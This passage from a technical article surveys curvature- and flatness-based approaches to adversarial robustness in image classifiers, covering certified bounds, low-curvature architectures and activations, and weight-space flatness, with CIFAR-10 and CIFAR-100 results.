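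A network can have a certified accuracy of zero and still resist attacks. Three- and four-layer sigmoid networks trained with PGD kept more than 96% accuracy under attack, although the method certified none of their images. The method works well only on networks trained to keep K small.

K also bounds the curvature over the entire input space, although a guarantee needs a bound only near the image. Singla and Feizi computed local bounds for two-layer networks, which raised the certified accuracy of a normally trained network from 54.17% to 58.06%. For deeper networks, a simple local version brought no significant improvement.

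The results on CIFAR-10 are much weaker. A four-layer fully connected network trained with the penalty, but without adversarial examples, had 48.28% clean accuracy and 21.07% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. That radius covers all changes of up to about 2.3/255 per pixel, compared with the usual 8/255. The clean accuracy is low because fully connected networks are poor at classifying photographs. The formula also applies to convolutional networks, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication, but the product would have many more factors for a deep network.

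### Networks built for low curvature

Srinivas derived a similar layer-by-layer bound for normalized curvature, the largest eigenvalue divided by the gradient's length, and designed an architecture to keep it small. The activation function is a shifted softplus with an adjustable sharpness β:

log((1 + e^(βz)) / 2) / β

The activation function approaches ReLU as β grows and the straight line z/2 as β approaches zero. The network learns a separate β for each layer, and training penalizes large values. Another penalty limits how much batch normalization can amplify its input, and the remaining layers can't increase a vector's length.

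The proven bound multiplies the layers' slopes together, but this product grows too quickly to be a practical penalty, so Srinivas penalizes a sum of separate terms. The robustness results come from running attacks and are not certified. The table covers ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and reports their accuracy under the targeted version of Auto-PGD.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalized curvature | Accuracy under attack |
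|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 22.1% |
| Low-curvature architecture | 22.0 | 70 | 23.7% |
| Gradient norm penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 50.3% |
| Architecture and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 52.5% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 50.1% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 55.2% |

Low curvature alone added only 1.6 points. The low-curvature network and the adversarially trained one have almost the same normalized curvature, yet their accuracies under attack differ by more than 31 points. Their slopes differ by a factor of almost three. This is strong evidence that a gentle slope accounts for most of the robustness in this experiment, with curvature making a small further contribution. (The radius was probably small, since the adversarial training used perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1.)

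The result also shows that improving the worst-case distance needn't change what an attack achieves. The architecture lowered the average largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian from 6,062 to 1,144. If those averages held throughout the region, the lower bound on the distance needed to raise the loss by 1 would grow from 0.015 to 0.027. The formula assumes that the attacker can move along the gradient and the most curved direction at once, and that the curvature never weakens along the way, but real surfaces are rarely that bad.

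### Low-curvature activations in adversarial training

Changing only the activation function is a simpler way to lower curvature. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks on examples from 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255. They compared ReLU with smooth activation functions, including, from highest to lowest curvature, LiSHT, GeLU and SiLU. The largest eigenvalues of the input Hessian were higher in networks whose activation functions had higher curvature.

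The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD with five restarts. The "best" columns use the version of the network that did best on separate validation images.

| Activation | CIFAR-10, training images at end | CIFAR-10, test at end | CIFAR-10, test at best | CIFAR-100, test at end | CIFAR-100, test at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% | 18.62% | 22.48% |
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% | 18.81% | 25.91% |
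| GeLU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% | 21.56% | 26.33% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% | 24.29% | 25.82% |

SiLU mostly prevented robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy on test images late in training. On CIFAR-100, ReLU lost 7.1 points from its best checkpoint to the end of training, while SiLU lost 1.5. But SiLU's best checkpoint was no more robust than ReLU's on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank mainly because the network did worse on the training images.

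Singla and colleagues also tested the function z · sigmoid(βz), which curves more as β grows. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 increased overfitting, widening the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 1.8 to 38.6 points, but it also raised robust accuracy on test images from 45.24% to 50.63%. The effect on the gap doesn't seem to depend on smoothness, since a leaky ReLU, which has a corner but a smaller change of slope than ReLU, also reduced the gap.

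### Flatness in the weights

The loss can also be viewed as a function of the weights, with the image held fixed. Many training methods are designed to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights don't raise the loss much. An attacker changes only the image, and the loss can curve sharply as the image changes even when it is flat in the weights.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, found a link between the two surfaces in the last set of weights, W, which turns a vector of features φ(x) into logits. If an attack changes the features by ΔAφ, where Δ is a size and A is a rotation or reflection, then

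W(φ + ΔAφ) = (W + ΔWA)φ

Changing the features has the same effect as changing the weights W, so a loss that is flat in W can't rise quickly as the features change.

For the cross-entropy, they derived an exact expression for the sharpness of the loss in these weights, scaled by the size of the weights:

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · (sum over classes j of p_j(1 − p_j))

A low κ means a flat surface. The last factor depends only on the network's confidence. With two classes, it is 0.5 at the decision boundary and about 0.02 when the network gives one class 99% of the probability, whether or not that class is correct.

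Their bound on the rise in loss from a perturbation of length r is

L²κr² / (2b²) + cnL⁶r³ / (24b³)

Here L is the most that the features can change per unit change in the image, b is the smallest length of the feature vector, c is the number of classes and n is the number of features. The first term uses the flatness measured at the image. The second allows for changes in curvature farther away, which a measurement at one point can't detect. This second term remains even when κ is zero, so flatness alone can guarantee robustness only out to a limited distance.

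This distance can be short. With ten classes, 512 features, an allowed rise in loss of 0.5 and images scaled to a length of at most 1, a rough calculation gives a guarantee that ends at about 0.13/L in the most favourable case, where b equals L. The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation can reach a length of 0.031 on that scale, so the guarantee would cover it only for L below about 4, and L is usually large in real networks. Walter and colleagues don't present their bound as a tight guarantee.

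The bound also assumes that the weights are at a minimum, where the gradient with respect to them is zero. The cross-entropy of a single image never reaches one with finite weights. The weight gradient is small for confident predictions, but the term it contributes can still exceed the κ term when the perturbation is very short.

### Confident, flat and wrong

Walter and colleagues tested the link between flatness and robustness by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. This leaves every adversarial example unchanged but changes κ, because confidence grows with the logits. If there are only two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 2, multiplying the weights by 5 lowers κ by a factor of about 90.

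Walter and colleagues then measured the loss along the paths of a weak 25-step PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. With larger factors, the loss rose much less on most paths. At a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant along one example path and then rose abruptly. Images with lower κ tended to have wider flat regions around them, but the flat regions were still too small to prevent misclassification. They conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness.

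In another experiment, Walter and colleagues computed κ at each step of a stronger, ten-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. The value peaked near the decision boundary, where the network is least certain, then fell almost to zero while the loss remained high. The adversarial examples ended up in large, flat regions where the network was confident but wrong, which the paper calls the "Uncanny Valley". They report consistent results for four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

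Part of this pattern probably comes from the attack's objective. PGD keeps raising the cross-entropy after the decision has changed, which moves the image towards points that the network misclassifies with high confidence. An attack such as DeepFool, which stops just past the boundary, would end close to the peak in κ. Either way, a flat surface at an image doesn't show that the network has classified it correctly.

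Singla and Feizi's certificate uses the margin between logits, not probabilities, so confidence can't be mistaken for robustness in this way. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 50 multiplies m, G and K by 50 and leaves the safe distance unchanged.
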